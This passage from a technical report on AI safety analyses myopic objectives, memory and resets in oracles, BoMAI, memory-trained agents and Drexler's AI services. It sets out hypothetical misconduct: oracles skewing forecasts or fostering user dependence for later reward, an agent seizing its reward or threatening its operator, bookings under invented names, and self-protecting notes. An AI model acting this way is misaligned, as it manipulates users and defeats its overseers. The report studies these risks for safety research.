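Now let the oracle maximise the sum of its rewards over two weeks. The error still costs 0.09. But there is a 99 per cent chance that the managers read this week's forecast and a 1 per cent chance that next week's is erased and scored. When both happen, the expected score next week is higher by 100 − 4 = 96. The expected gain is

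0.99 × 0.01 × 96 ≈ 0.95,

about ten times the cost. In general, an error of size d pays whenever

d² < (1 − p) × (the reduction in next week's variance).

Making erasures rarer doesn't help, because p multiplied both sides and has cancelled out. The problem is that this week's answer can raise a later reward, even though it earns nothing itself. The oracle doesn't need memory for this either, because next Monday it can read the sales figures, see the block booking and give an honest forecast.

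In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learning systems exploit this kind of opportunity. In one test, a system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes all the variation from the other in the next round. In another test, the system either cooperates or defects in each round. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a whole point in the next round. Cooperating therefore gives a higher total if the weight w on the next round is greater than ½, and the researchers set w to zero.

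Ordinary learning methods almost always ignored the later benefit in both tests. This changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from its immediate score, yet large populations often gave up present score for future score. Copies that had made their own later rounds easier tended to be among the best when the worst were replaced. Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards, also failed in three runs out of five, without any outer selection. It cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time, apparently because it tends to repeat its choices, so it often collected the reward for earlier cooperation while cooperating again.

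Setting w to zero in the objective therefore doesn't guarantee a system that behaves as if w were zero. The developers have to look at the whole training process, including how they choose which versions to keep. The cooperation test is also good evidence that a system can learn to favour its own future without memory of its past moves. The system was a single number that set the probability of defecting. It had no input and no notes, and its last move was stored in the environment rather than in the system.

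Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner gave up reward, the next to arrive got the benefit. This greatly reduced the problem in the small tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training predicted users' clicks more accurately and changed their interests faster and by more.

Approval can take the place of accuracy. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an oracle that earns its user's approval in every round. It can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more reliant on it. In Oberman's numerical example, the second kind costs 0.1 of approval at once. If the user starts with no reliance, it adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round, and each round counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before.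 In a session of n rounds, a first answer of this kind earns back

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹).

This comes to 0.097 with 15 rounds, just under the cost, and 0.102 with 16, just over it. The oracle's best strategy is therefore never to build reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but to build it in sessions of 16. The exact threshold depends on numbers that Oberman chose for illustration, but the example shows how an oracle with the same abilities and scoring can be harmless in short sessions but not in slightly longer ones.

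Oberman calls the reset at the end of each session a memory wipe, but in the model it resets the user's reliance. Deleting a real oracle's records overnight would leave the user just as ready to follow its advice the next morning, and if the reward counted the next morning's approval, building reliance would still increase the reward. Oberman lists memory, the length of the relationship and the length of the deployment as things that separate safe from unsafe uses. The calculation depends on how far into the future the reward counts approval and on whether the user's reliance lasts that long. Even a reset that restored the user's independence would not undo the effects of advice already followed.

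### What memory adds

The safety of both designs thus depends on how many questions the reward covers. Once it covers several, memory begins to matter, because it helps the oracle keep to a plan. In Oberman's example without resets, the formula for the best strategy gives 64 reliance-building answers in a row, followed by plain helpful answers. By the end of the first 64, about 47 per cent of the user's behaviour follows the advice. To follow this schedule, an oracle needs some indication of how far it has got. The oracle in the model has access to the user's level of reliance. A real one would need a count or a file on the user, or would have to guess from the user's latest message.

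The 100-letter sentence is harder because the 37th answer has to supply the 37th letter. An oracle that has been reset 36 times could work out which letter is due if the questions are numbered, but it also has to choose the same sentence each time. If two sentences would serve equally well and the oracle picked one at random in each session, the chance of all 100 choices matching would be 1 in 2⁹⁹, and a mixture of the two would probably be gibberish. A clever oracle might avoid this problem with a fixed rule, such as always taking the alphabetically first sentence. So resetting makes the plan harder without ruling it out, much as Armstrong suggested with "certain types". A one-line note recording the chosen sentence and the next letter would remove both difficulties. It would also let the oracle adjust the plan when the operators skip a question or react unexpectedly.

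If the reward really stops at the end of the present episode, the note has no such use, because finishing the sentence later would earn nothing now. A later design, BoMAI, relies on this. It remembers everything but seeks reward only in the present episode.

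## BoMAI: a design that remembers everything but seeks reward only in the present episode

A system that learns from rewards may do better by seizing control of the rewards than by earning them. If it could overpower the people who score it, it could give itself the maximum score from then on. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a very capable agent designed to have nothing to gain from such a takeover. Its safety comes from a sealed room and from a reward that stops at the end of the episode, so it doesn't have to forget anything.

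### The room, the history and the objective

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays a short text, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the episode ends before the door unlocks, and any remaining steps get a reward of zero. The operator can then leave and act on what BoMAI wrote. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

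BoMAI keeps its whole history, h: every text it has printed, every reply and every reward since the first episode. From this it learns a world-model, a program that predicts the next reply and reward from everything that has happened so far. It begins with an enormous set of candidate world-models, each with a prior probability, and updates them by Bayes' rule:

P(model | h) ∝ P(model) × P(h | model).

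At the start of each episode BoMAI takes the most probable model. It then chooses its actions to maximize

V = E[ rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_end | h ],

where rⱼ is the reward at the present step, r_end is the reward at the last step of the present episode, and E is the expected value according to the chosen model. The history h, to the right of the bar, goes back to the beginning. The sum on the left ends with the episode. BoMAI therefore has a complete memory and a weight of w = 0 on every later episode.

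### Matching a human mentor

An agent also needs to find out what works, and experimenting at random would not be enough in a complicated world. In some episodes, therefore, a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all of BoMAI's actions. The probability that the mentor takes over an episode is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it, up to a maximum of 1, so BoMAI calls on the mentor less often as it learns.

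Cohen and colleagues prove that if p is the probability that BoMAI calls on the mentor in a given episode, the expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite. For example, p could fall from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. BoMAI would then never entirely stop calling on the mentor, but the expected number of calls would be only seven or eight in the first thousand episodes and about 14 in the first million.

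The main result about BoMAI's ability is that, with probability 1,

lim inf (V_BoMAI − V_mentor) ≥ 0,

where each V is the expected reward for an episode in the real environment. In words, pick any shortfall, however small, and BoMAI will do worse than the mentor by more than that in only a finite number of episodes. The reason is that BoMAI's predictions become accurate both for its own plans and for the mentor's. Since it picks the plan that its model scores highest, and the mentor's way of acting is one of the options, it cannot keep doing noticeably worse. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better, because people do not learn everything they could from what they observe. That is a guess and not part of the theorem.

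The theorem assumes that BoMAI's initial candidates include both the true environment and the mentor's true way of acting. To guarantee this, developers might have to include every possible computer program, and BoMAI would then need to simulate the entire world along with countless alternatives, which is impossible in practice. Cohen and colleagues compare BoMAI to minimax, a theoretical method for playing board games that came long before AlphaZero. They hope that developers can carry BoMAI's safety features over to a practical system.

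### Why influence outside the room earns nothing

The safety argument starts from BoMAI's objective, which is to maximize reward in the present episode only. Its text cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, which ends the episode and makes its rewards final. So nothing that happens outside can increase the reward BoMAI is trying to maximize. If it persuaded the operator to give it control of the national power grid, the operator would have to leave the room to do it, and BoMAI would get no extra reward for it.

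But BoMAI has to learn that this is its situation, and its history doesn't settle what counts as the reward. In one world-model, the reward is the number that the operator enters, while in another it is the number eventually contained in the memory cell where the computer stores the reward. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer, the two models predict all past rewards equally well. Under the second model, however, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting, after leaving the room, some process that later changes the cell to 1.

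Cohen and colleagues address this through the prior probabilities. Each candidate model has ℓ cells of working space for calculations during an episode and unlimited space between episodes. Its prior probability is proportional to βˡ, where β is a number between 0 and 1, so models that need more space during an episode start with less weight. The first model can treat the outside world as frozen while the operator is in the room and update it afterwards. The second has to compute what will happen outside before it can predict the reward, which should take extra space. Suppose it needs ten more cells. Other things being equal, it starts with about a thousandth of the first model's weight if β = 1/2, and a ten-billionth if β = 1/10. Since both models fit the history equally well, the evidence never changes this ratio.

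The formal result calls a model "benign" if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in the same episode caused. It assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign takes more space than the true one. On this assumption,

P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI uses only benign models) → 1 as β → 0.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) conclude in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that BoMAI eventually learns that intervening in the outside world has no effect on its reward.

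### Where the proof could fail

The theorem sets no limit on how long "eventually" could be, so it guarantees nothing about even the first million episodes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that rewards stop when the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but they have not proved it. The theorem doesn't give a value of β that is small enough, and a very small β would also reduce the weight of the true model compared with simpler false ones, so BoMAI would need more experience to become accurate.

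The evidence for the space assumption is thin. For each of ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard, Cohen and colleagues took the smallest neural network that performed above the median and compared its width with the number of variables describing the task. The widths ran from 8, for a pendulum with 3 variables, to 1,600, for a walking robot with 24. But the network for another walking task with 24 variables had a width of only 400, so the number of variables was not the only factor. These networks had learned to act in small simulations, which is very different from modelling a room and the world around it. Cohen and colleagues present the comparison only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption.

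BoMAI's designers would put the operator in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between the layers and a metal cage to block radio signals. The operator would type by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rose during an episode, the system would erase the computer's memory and blow up the installation with the operator inside. The designers consider the job much safer than coal mining. The hardest leak to prevent is sound travelling through the glass box's supports. The designers think a nation or a large company could afford to build the installation.

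Even in a perfect room, BoMAI earns its reward by convincing the operator, who may not be able to tell a convincing answer from a correct one. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can find the mistake and try again. For example, the operators could then ask BoMAI for the best argument against its own proposal. That works for a research plan, but people might discover an error in the design of a dam only when the dam fails. Such accidents remain possible because the theorem rules out only a motive for causing harm outside the room.

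BoMAI might also threaten to cause a disaster unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. The reply is sound, provided the operator realises this while still in the room.

### Resets and open workspaces

Armstrong recommended resetting an oracle after each run, but resetting BoMAI would be a mistake because its safety theorem depends on its history. BoMAI becomes unambitious by gathering enough experience to learn how its rewards work. Each reset would return it to its initial beliefs, for which the theorem gives no guarantee.

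Statelessness is therefore not necessary for this kind of safety. BoMAI's history includes its own earlier texts, so it could leave instructions for itself to find in a later episode, but doing so would gain it no reward in the present one. The proof covers an agent that calculates the best plan for an objective its designers wrote down. It does not establish whether a trained neural network would have such an objective.

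A myopic objective is not sufficient either. The travel service with a workspace has a myopic fare watch, but the episode lasts for weeks, during which the service can send messages and make reservations. It might reserve dozens of seats under invented names and release them all near the end so that the airline cuts its prices to fill the plane. If this works, the reward arrives in the same episode. The workspace therefore violates BoMAI's premise that the agent cannot affect the outside world until its rewards are final.

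The premise fails when people or programs outside BoMAI's room can read what the system writes, and respond to it, before the episode ends. A fare watch that books tickets by itself has to allow this. Stored files do not cause the failure. BoMAI already remembers everything, so the operators could put a filing cabinet of notes in its room without weakening the argument. They could even feed in the day's fares from outside, as long as nothing went back out.

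### How training can undo a myopic objective

BoMAI's designers wrote w = 0 directly into its algorithm. Developers of neural networks instead choose a training process, and in the 2020 experiments by Krueger and colleagues, some learners trained with w = 0 still cooperated for the sake of the next round.

Krueger and colleagues ran further tests and identified two causes. One is selection over a longer period. They added an outer learning process that adjusted the learner to increase its total reward over the last T rounds. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, so that the total included the later benefit of cooperating.

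The other cause is a correlation between a learner's past and present behaviour, and it can operate with no view of later rounds at all. The learner's reward depended on its present move and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gives half a point more reward in the present round. But suppose a learner goes through two phases of equal length, cooperating 95 per cent of the time in one and defecting 95 per cent of the time in the other. Most of its cooperative moves then follow other cooperative moves, and most of its defections follow other defections. Across both phases, its average reward is −0.095 when it cooperates and −0.405 when it defects. A method that compares only these averages will rate cooperating higher, and will favour a habit that raises the learner's reward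 in later rounds.

Notes that last between sessions could strengthen this effect. If the same instructions guide the work on Monday and Tuesday, behaviour on the two days will be more alike. Good results on Tuesday may then count in favour of Tuesday's behaviour, even though they came from similar behaviour on Monday.

In the simulated news recommender, selection among copies increased the changes in the audience only when the learners' accuracy was above about 60 per cent. At lower accuracy, it made the changes smaller. The experiments were very small, but they suggest that a developer who found no sign of the problem in a weak model could still find it in a stronger one trained in the same way.

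### Rewarding a model for its notes

Krueger's learners lost their myopia by accident, but developers can also remove it deliberately by rewarding a model for notes that help it later. A note written on Monday may not be useful until Thursday. If developers score each day separately, the note doesn't affect Monday's reward. To teach note-writing through rewards, they must either count Thursday's score towards Monday's work or test the note as soon as the model writes it. Research from 2025 and 2026 includes both approaches.

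*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to read documents too long for a single input. The model reads about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, rewrites a note of at most 1,024 tokens after each chunk, and finally answers a question using only the note. The reward depends on the final answer and is applied equally to every earlier step, so all 12 rounds of reading a 60,000-token document share it. Each round is a separate call with a fresh input, so the reward crosses from one call to the next, but it never extends beyond one question about one document. The objective is therefore still myopic if the episode is defined as answering that question.

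*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to manage a store of information from conversations. The model decides whether to add, change or delete an entry, or to leave the store alone. In one dialogue, a man who has adopted a dog called Buddy mentions that he has adopted another called Scout. The untrained model took this for a contradiction and deleted the entry about Buddy. The trained model changed the entry to include both dogs. During training, Yan and colleagues applied each edit and then had a second model, which stayed fixed, answer a related question from the store. They rewarded the edit if the answer was right. The dialogues span many sessions, but each edit is rewarded only for the answer to the question that tests it.

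The span grows with Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. Their method, LaMer, gives a model up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and it reads this before the next attempt. The training rewards the reflection according to how well the next attempt goes. Earlier actions receive credit for later attempts as well:

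R₁ + wR₂ + w²R₃, with w = 0.6.

This is the non-myopic objective from the beginning of the report, with each attempt as an episode. Suppose a model has two attempts at a game of Minesweeper. If it simply plays to win, it wins half the time on each attempt. If it uses the first attempt to explore the board, it wins that attempt only 30 per cent of the time, but after a failure it wins the second 90 per cent of the time. Play stops after a win, so the expected scores are

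playing to win: 0.5 + w × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.25w

exploring first: 0.3 + w × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.3 + 0.63w.

With w = 0 the model should play to win. With w = 0.6, exploring first scores 0.678 and playing to win scores 0.65, so the training teaches the model to give up some success now for more later. Jiang and colleagues report gains over ordinary reinforcement learning of 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. However, every attempt starts from the same position, so the model can carry forward only its record of earlier attempts and its reflections on them.

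Two methods from March 2026 have a similar structure. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) treats a series of searches as one long "meta-episode" and carries reflections from each search to the next. *MAGE* (2026) rewards each attempt for improving on the previous one and gives earlier actions credit for later attempts.

A later method for conversations does reward notes across sessions. In *Memory-R2*, Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) observe that memory "turns the agent's past actions into part of its future environment". They train a model to maintain a store over 8, then 16, then 32 sessions, using two rewards. The local reward depends on a test of the store immediately after a session. The global reward depends on a test after the last session, with questions about facts from each earlier one, and gives each session credit for its own facts.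 If the model records a fact in session 1 and deletes it in session 20, session 1 can earn the local reward for that fact but not the global one.

The global reward therefore favours notes that survive the model's later editing. Accurate, well-organised notes should survive, but a trivial note labelled "essential, never delete" might too, and the reward would encourage the label if it worked. The model has few opportunities to do anything worse, because the dialogues already exist when training begins and it cannot influence what anyone in them says next.

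Liao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemQ*, extend the reward furthest, to an endless series of separate tasks. The language model itself never changes. What the system learns is a value for each stored memory, which helps it decide which memories to retrieve. A memory gets credit for the present task and also for the value of the new memory that the task produces:

present reward + w × (value of the new memory).

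Suppose one memory would give an 80 per cent chance of success now and lead to a new memory worth 0.3, while another would give a 70 per cent chance and lead to one worth 0.6. With w = 0.5, the first scores 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.95 and the second scores 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1. Other things being equal, the system comes to favour the second, accepting a lower chance of success on the present task. The retrieval software is then no longer myopic, though the model may be as myopic as before. With w = 0, as in an earlier system called MemRL, the system would favour the first memory.

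Liao and colleagues assume that the system cannot influence which tasks arrive. This limits it to earning later reward through its own memory, much as the sealed room limits BoMAI. A commercial assistant can influence its tasks, because what people ask next week depends partly on what it told them this week. If developers trained such an assistant on live use with the same objective, it could earn later reward by changing its users as well as its memory.

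| Method | What determines the reward | Span of the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MemAgent, Yu and colleagues | The final answer about a document | All the notes for one question |
| Memory-R1, Yan and colleagues | An answer given after an edit | One edit |
| LaMer, Jiang and colleagues | Success in this attempt and, at a discount, later ones | Up to three attempts at one task |
| Memory-R2, Yan and colleagues | Answers after each session and after the last | Up to 32 sessions |
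| MemQ, Liao and colleagues | Success in this task and, at a discount, later ones | An unlimited series of tasks |

Rewards that span sessions are not yet the norm. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) reports that most such methods still depend mainly on whether the final answer is correct, or give feedback on only one stage of the work. But *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) calls reinforcement learning "particularly valuable" once memory spans several episodes, because later rewards can show which memories are worth keeping.

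Developers can keep the objective myopic by testing each edit immediately, as in Memory-R1, or by training the model to copy good examples of note-keeping, with no reward. Yan, Yang and colleagues also tried the second method, using examples written by GPT-5. On a 100-point measure of how closely the answers matched the correct ones, copying scored 42.8 with one base model and 39.5 with another, while their best reward-trained versions scored 45.0 and 43.1. Both methods may do less well with notes whose value becomes clear only after dozens of sessions, which are the notes that the global reward in Memory-R2 is meant to improve.

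## Drexler's AI services: bounded tasks and learning kept apart from use

In 2019, Drexler proposed an arrangement in which developers train AI systems in one place and customers use finished systems that do their jobs without learning from the work. Memory-R1 and Memory-R2 take nearly the opposite approach and train a model to keep collecting knowledge while it works.

Drexler's report grew out of documents he shared between 2016 and 2018, when writers on AI safety usually pictured advanced AI as a single agent that rewrites itself to become more intelligent. He looked instead at how companies already make AI. Researchers find general methods, developers combine them into a product for a particular task, and the product performs the task. As AI takes over more of this work, developing new services becomes a service itself. A customer with an unusual problem can then order a system to solve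 it, so the services together can eventually do almost anything, although no single one can. In a 2018 talk, Drexler said that this comprehensiveness, the C in CAIS, "does the work of the G in AGI".

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the services model with Drexler several times, points out a parallel between the model and Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology, in which Drexler favoured precise manufacturing over machines that copy themselves (*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo, 2019).

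### Tasks that end

Around 1990 Drexler discussed the dangers of AI with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess might set out to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. The goal puts no limit on the resources the machine may use, even though it sounds modest.

Drexler would put the limits into the objective. It should cover only a certain place, period and kind of result, and it should charge the system for the resources it uses and for unintended effects that people care about. Roughly,

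score = value of the result by the deadline − cost of resources − cost of side effects.

A system with a bounded task is scored only on what happens before its deadline, so preparing for anything later takes effort without improving the score. Money, computing power and protection against shutdown are useful for almost any goal about the distant future, which is why many researchers expect agents with very different long-term goals to seek them. A system that has to translate one paragraph by noon would only lose time by doing so.

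Drexler concludes that harder optimization can make a system safer. Well-optimized components, he writes, will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". An ability that a task does not need uses resources without improving performance, so an efficient translation program will not contain a route planner, just as a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers.

The harm from side effects is the hardest part of the score to estimate, because someone has to specify which effects matter. Drexler suggested training a separate model on news, law, fiction and advice columns to predict what people would object to. Language models can now predict this fairly well in everyday cases, though they have far less evidence to draw on when a plan has no precedent.

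This argument depends on tasks being bounded and does not require statelessness. A translation service that kept every document it had ever handled would still gain nothing by looking beyond the current one. The service can also have broad knowledge, and Drexler would like it to know history, chemistry and human psychology because they improve translations.

But an objective like this discourages a system from building a useful memory. Suppose a service earns 90 points for a good translation of a contract and loses a point for every minute of computing. The job takes 20 minutes, so the score is 70. Compiling a glossary would take another three minutes and save five minutes on each of the next ten contracts. That would save 47 minutes overall, but it would lower the score for this contract to 67. A developer who optimizes the service one contract at a time will therefore get one that never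 compiles a glossary.

The translation task stays bounded if the developer makes the glossary a separate job with its own score, much as Memory-R1 tests each edit immediately, or has ordinary software save everything automatically. Counting the next ten contracts in the translator's score would also produce a glossary, but the translator could then raise its score by influencing which contracts arrive next. Retrieval memory is compatible with Drexler's bounds as long as nobody rewards the service for the later effects of its notes.

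### What a component does not know

Developers often cannot tell how a neural network represents information, but Drexler points out that they can still know a good deal about what information it lacks, because they control its inputs. Information missing from those inputs, in both training and use, will also be missing from the network's outputs.

Inference blurs this limit but does not remove it. A clever system might work out a lot of chemistry from physics, but not the text of a Wikipedia article. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler 2015), an earlier paper on using very intelligent systems that nobody fully understands, gives vocabulary as an example, since no amount of intelligence would let a system guess the dictionary of Chicomuceltec, a Mayan language, from general principles.

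The limit also holds along a chain of components. A component cannot pass on information that it does not have, even if it communicates with the others in a code that people cannot read. Information theorists have a theorem to this effect, the data-processing inequality. If a fact X can influence an output Z only through an input Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If Y reveals nothing about X, neither does Z.

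This requires a complete account of Y, but not a bounded task. The account is much easier to give for a stateless component, because Y then consists of the training data and the present request. If the component has retrieval memory, Y also includes whatever earlier requests left in the store.

For example, a traveller might give the booking service her home address on Monday, to order a taxi, and the dates of her family's holiday on Thursday. Each request is harmless alone, but together they show when her house will be empty. A stateless service never has both facts in one call, but a service with retrieval memory may put Monday's address into Thursday's prompt and pass both to a hotel's booking system. An auditor would have to check combinations as well as single entries, and 200 saved entries already make 19,900 pairs.

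Retrieval memory also weakens this protection where it matters most for today's products. Language models are trained on so much public text that developers can no longer count on them to lack information about history, politics or chemistry. The information they do lack is mostly recent or private, such as what happened this morning, who the user is, or what the user's company plans to do, and a memory store supplies it.

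Drexler also claims that computers make it easier to separate doing a job from learning from it. The two are hard to separate in a person, though he observes that an expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve difficult problems brilliantly. A computer's memory is a distinct physical part, so engineers can let a system perform a task without letting it accumulate anything. Retrieval memory is also kept in a distinct store that an operator can read or disconnect, but the product learns on the job while the store is connected.

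### Starting every job from the same checkpoint

A diagram in the 2019 report lists "checkpoint/restart" among six ways to constrain an AI system from outside, and gives its purpose as controlling what information the system retains. The 2015 paper explains how it works. Developers save the system in a fixed state, or checkpoint, and start every task from there:

(y, m′) = f(x, m₀).

The system may store anything during the job, but the operators discard m′ when the job ends, and the next job begins with m₀ again.

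This is the same operation as Armstrong's reset. Armstrong wanted to interrupt long-term plans, whereas Drexler was mainly concerned with what a narrow specialist might learn about the world from its work. A system that designs pumps should know about pumps, but after a thousand orders it might notice that many of them have to run silently at great depth and infer that it is working for a navy. If it starts each order from the checkpoint, that order is its only evidence about the customer. Drexler adds that there are ordinary engineering reasons for this arrangement, since a system that does not change between tasks behaves consistently and is easier to debug. His 2019 report also lists memory-free components among the obstacles to secret cooperation between systems.

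Restarting a system after each job makes it stateless between jobs, but this is of little use unless the jobs are bounded. If a job lasts a year, the system accumulates information the whole time. The travel service could restart after every completed booking and still spend weeks collecting notes on one fare.

Drexler allowed for a looser policy because some learning from past work is too valuable to discard. His example is a set of specialists that design machines together. One proposes designs, another tests them in simulation, and a curator decides which are new and good enough to keep. The curator stores these in a standard form in a catalogue, where the others can look them up later. In the 2019 version, a shared library serves the same purpose.

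This is close to retrieval memory, but Drexler's curator keeps what is useful for later designs and little else. A catalogue entry for a bracket might give its material, weight and maximum load. The saved conversation about the same bracket would also contain the client's name, the reason for the hurry and perhaps an instruction to use the same supplier next time. Most of the memory systems described so far store free text, because they must handle whatever people say.

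Restarting the model does little good if the software then gives it the old notes. To return the whole system to its checkpoint, operators have to roll back the notes too, and customers would lose the preferences they wanted it to remember. A form with fixed fields, like the one on the simple booking site, is a reasonable compromise for seats and meals but would be a poor one for an assistant that helps write a book.

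Drexler wrote in 2015 that these techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, because people could combine narrow specialists into a system with practically unlimited abilities.

### A fleet of cars and a private notebook

The services can still improve with experience. Drexler's example is Tesla, which was making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware when he wrote. The cars sent their experience to the company instead of learning individually. The company used all of it to train an improved version of the driving software, which it tested before release.

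Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in 500,000 hours of driving and each car drives 400 hours a year. One car would encounter it about once in 1,250 years, while a fleet of 100,000 cars would encounter it 80 times a year, or every four or five days. In general, N cars gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need. If the developers correct a fault as soon as it first appears, the chance that any particular car suffers it is also about 1/N.

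Drexler thought that a car that learned only from its own driving could not compete with cars whose software is trained in a development centre and issued in fixed releases. He therefore thought it a mistake to assume that advanced systems would improve by modifying themselves.

Retrieval memory reverses this arrangement. The developers test the model f, perhaps with an empty store. Each customer then uses f with a different store, which changes after every session. A company that issues a release every month tests twelve combinations of model and store a year, but if a million customers' stores each change once a day, they create 365 million new combinations in that time.

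| | Pooled learning | Retrieval memory in one copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What changes | The model that all customers use | The notes that one customer's copy reads |
| When it changes | At a release | After any session |
| Who checks the change | Testers, before the release | Nobody, unless the developer adds a check |
| Whom a mistake affects | Everyone | One customer, or a group that shares the store |
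| Who benefits from a correction | Everyone, after the next release | Usually the same customer |

A mistake in one store stays there, whereas a bad release reaches the whole fleet overnight. But local mistakes are harder to find. Suppose the travel service books a cheap night bus for a student whose father is paying, and saves the note "customer accepts any discomfort to save money" in his file. It may then put him on night buses for years. If he complains, someone might correct his file, but the same misunderstanding would remain in other people's files.

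Developers could test a sample of real stores, with their owners' permission. But finding no fault in 1,000 random stores would still allow for as many as 3,000 faulty ones among a million, by the arithmetic Armstrong applied to oracles' answers. Developers could also use something like Drexler's curator to check each entry before it takes effect, though the checker would have to understand what an innocent-looking sentence might do in a future prompt.

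Testing before release requires each copy to stay the same until the next release. It also works far better with bounded tasks, though it does not strictly require them. A tester can watch a translation from beginning to end, but a week-long test of a year-long task covers only the beginning, when a bad plan and a good one may look alike.

Pooled learning can also reintroduce an incentive to influence later episodes. Suppose a company tries ten versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the most subscribers after six months. It has then selected for effects that take six months to appear, even if it trained every version on single conversations. The population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' experiments had the same weakness. The test before release helps only if somebody looks for such effects.

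### Services that are already agents

Drexler does not draw a firm line between services and agents, although LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* contrasts bounded services with agents that pursue open-ended goals for an unlimited time. Asked in 2018 when a service becomes an agent, he replied that nobody has a sharp definition and that many services *are* agents. A self-driving car, for example, plans, makes decisions and acts in the world, but its goal is to complete a particular trip.

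Drexler acknowledges that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents". He also warns that services working together might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and he calls for research on when this would happen.

He does reject the idea that a group of intelligent services must amount to one big agent. One reason is that a group may have no consistent set of preferences, even if each member does. Consider three services that help to choose a flight:

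| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price service | A | B | C |
| Comfort service | B | C | A |
| Punctuality service | C | A | B |

If they vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. No ranking of the flights fits these results, so one cannot describe the group as an agent trying to get its favourite.

This shows only that a group of services need not be an agent, so a particular group could still be one. If all three services read a shared note with the instruction "choose whatever keeps this customer with us", they might all rank the same flight first. That would remove the disagreement that kept them from acting as one agent, even though none of the services had changed.

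Drexler also describes a kind of self-preservation that doesn't require an agent. Companies keep useful software and scrap software that causes trouble, so the systems that remain tend to be ones that keep themselves running and don't disrupt their own work. He compares such tendencies to those of an economy or an ecosystem, which it would be misleading to describe as having a will. Stored memory probably strengthens this tendency. A family that leaves a travel service after five years loses the preferences it has built up there, so it has a reason to stay even if a competitor is slightly better. The stored preferences help the service last longer, even if it has no aim beyond the current booking.

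### Ngo's objections

Ngo agreed with much of the forecast. He expected services to be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do them all. His main objection was that it is hard to make powerful services safe individually, and hard to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

One of his examples was the essay he was writing. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading, and he kept revising it as he wrote, drawing on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how one service would do the understanding and pass it to another to do the writing. He allowed that an intelligent system might have parts, but argued that people may be unable to specify or even understand those parts without making the system much less capable. If having parts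 were enough, he noted, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service.

Drexler had replied to this kind of argument in the report. He argued that components can have distinct jobs and still share internal representations, and he expected focused training to produce more reliable abilities than training one system on everything. A driving system, for instance, might rarely see a child chase a ball into the road, but a separate model of human behaviour could have learned that behaviour from playgrounds.

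Developers can now also meet part of Ngo's objection by giving the services shared notes. One service can read the sources and record an impression, another can draft a paragraph, and a third can revise the impression when the draft exposes a mistake. The services work together better because each can read what the others have learned, but the notes add state, which removes some of the protection that came from keeping information out.

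Ngo also doubted that the service in charge of the others could have a short task. To carry out a complicated plan, it would need a broad understanding of the world and perhaps arbitrarily long episodes to monitor the plan to the end. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He guessed that Drexler would divide this service into bounded services too. Drexler's report does treat choosing services, supplying resources and checking quality as separate, bounded tasks.

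When a long task is split among bounded services, control of its aim depends on who can change the plan. Suppose a company wants to organize a conference a year from now. It could run one overseer for the whole year and reward it at the end, or it could run 52 weekly services, each of which reads the plan, does that week's work and is scored on it. In the second arrangement, no service has an objective longer than a week, and the long-term aim is in the written plan. If only the organizers can change the plan, they remain in charge of the aim. If each weekly service can rewrite it, small revisions could add up to a different conference from the one the organizers asked for, even though every service had a short-term objective. Restarting the system from a checkpoint each week would prevent this only if the restart also restored the plan.

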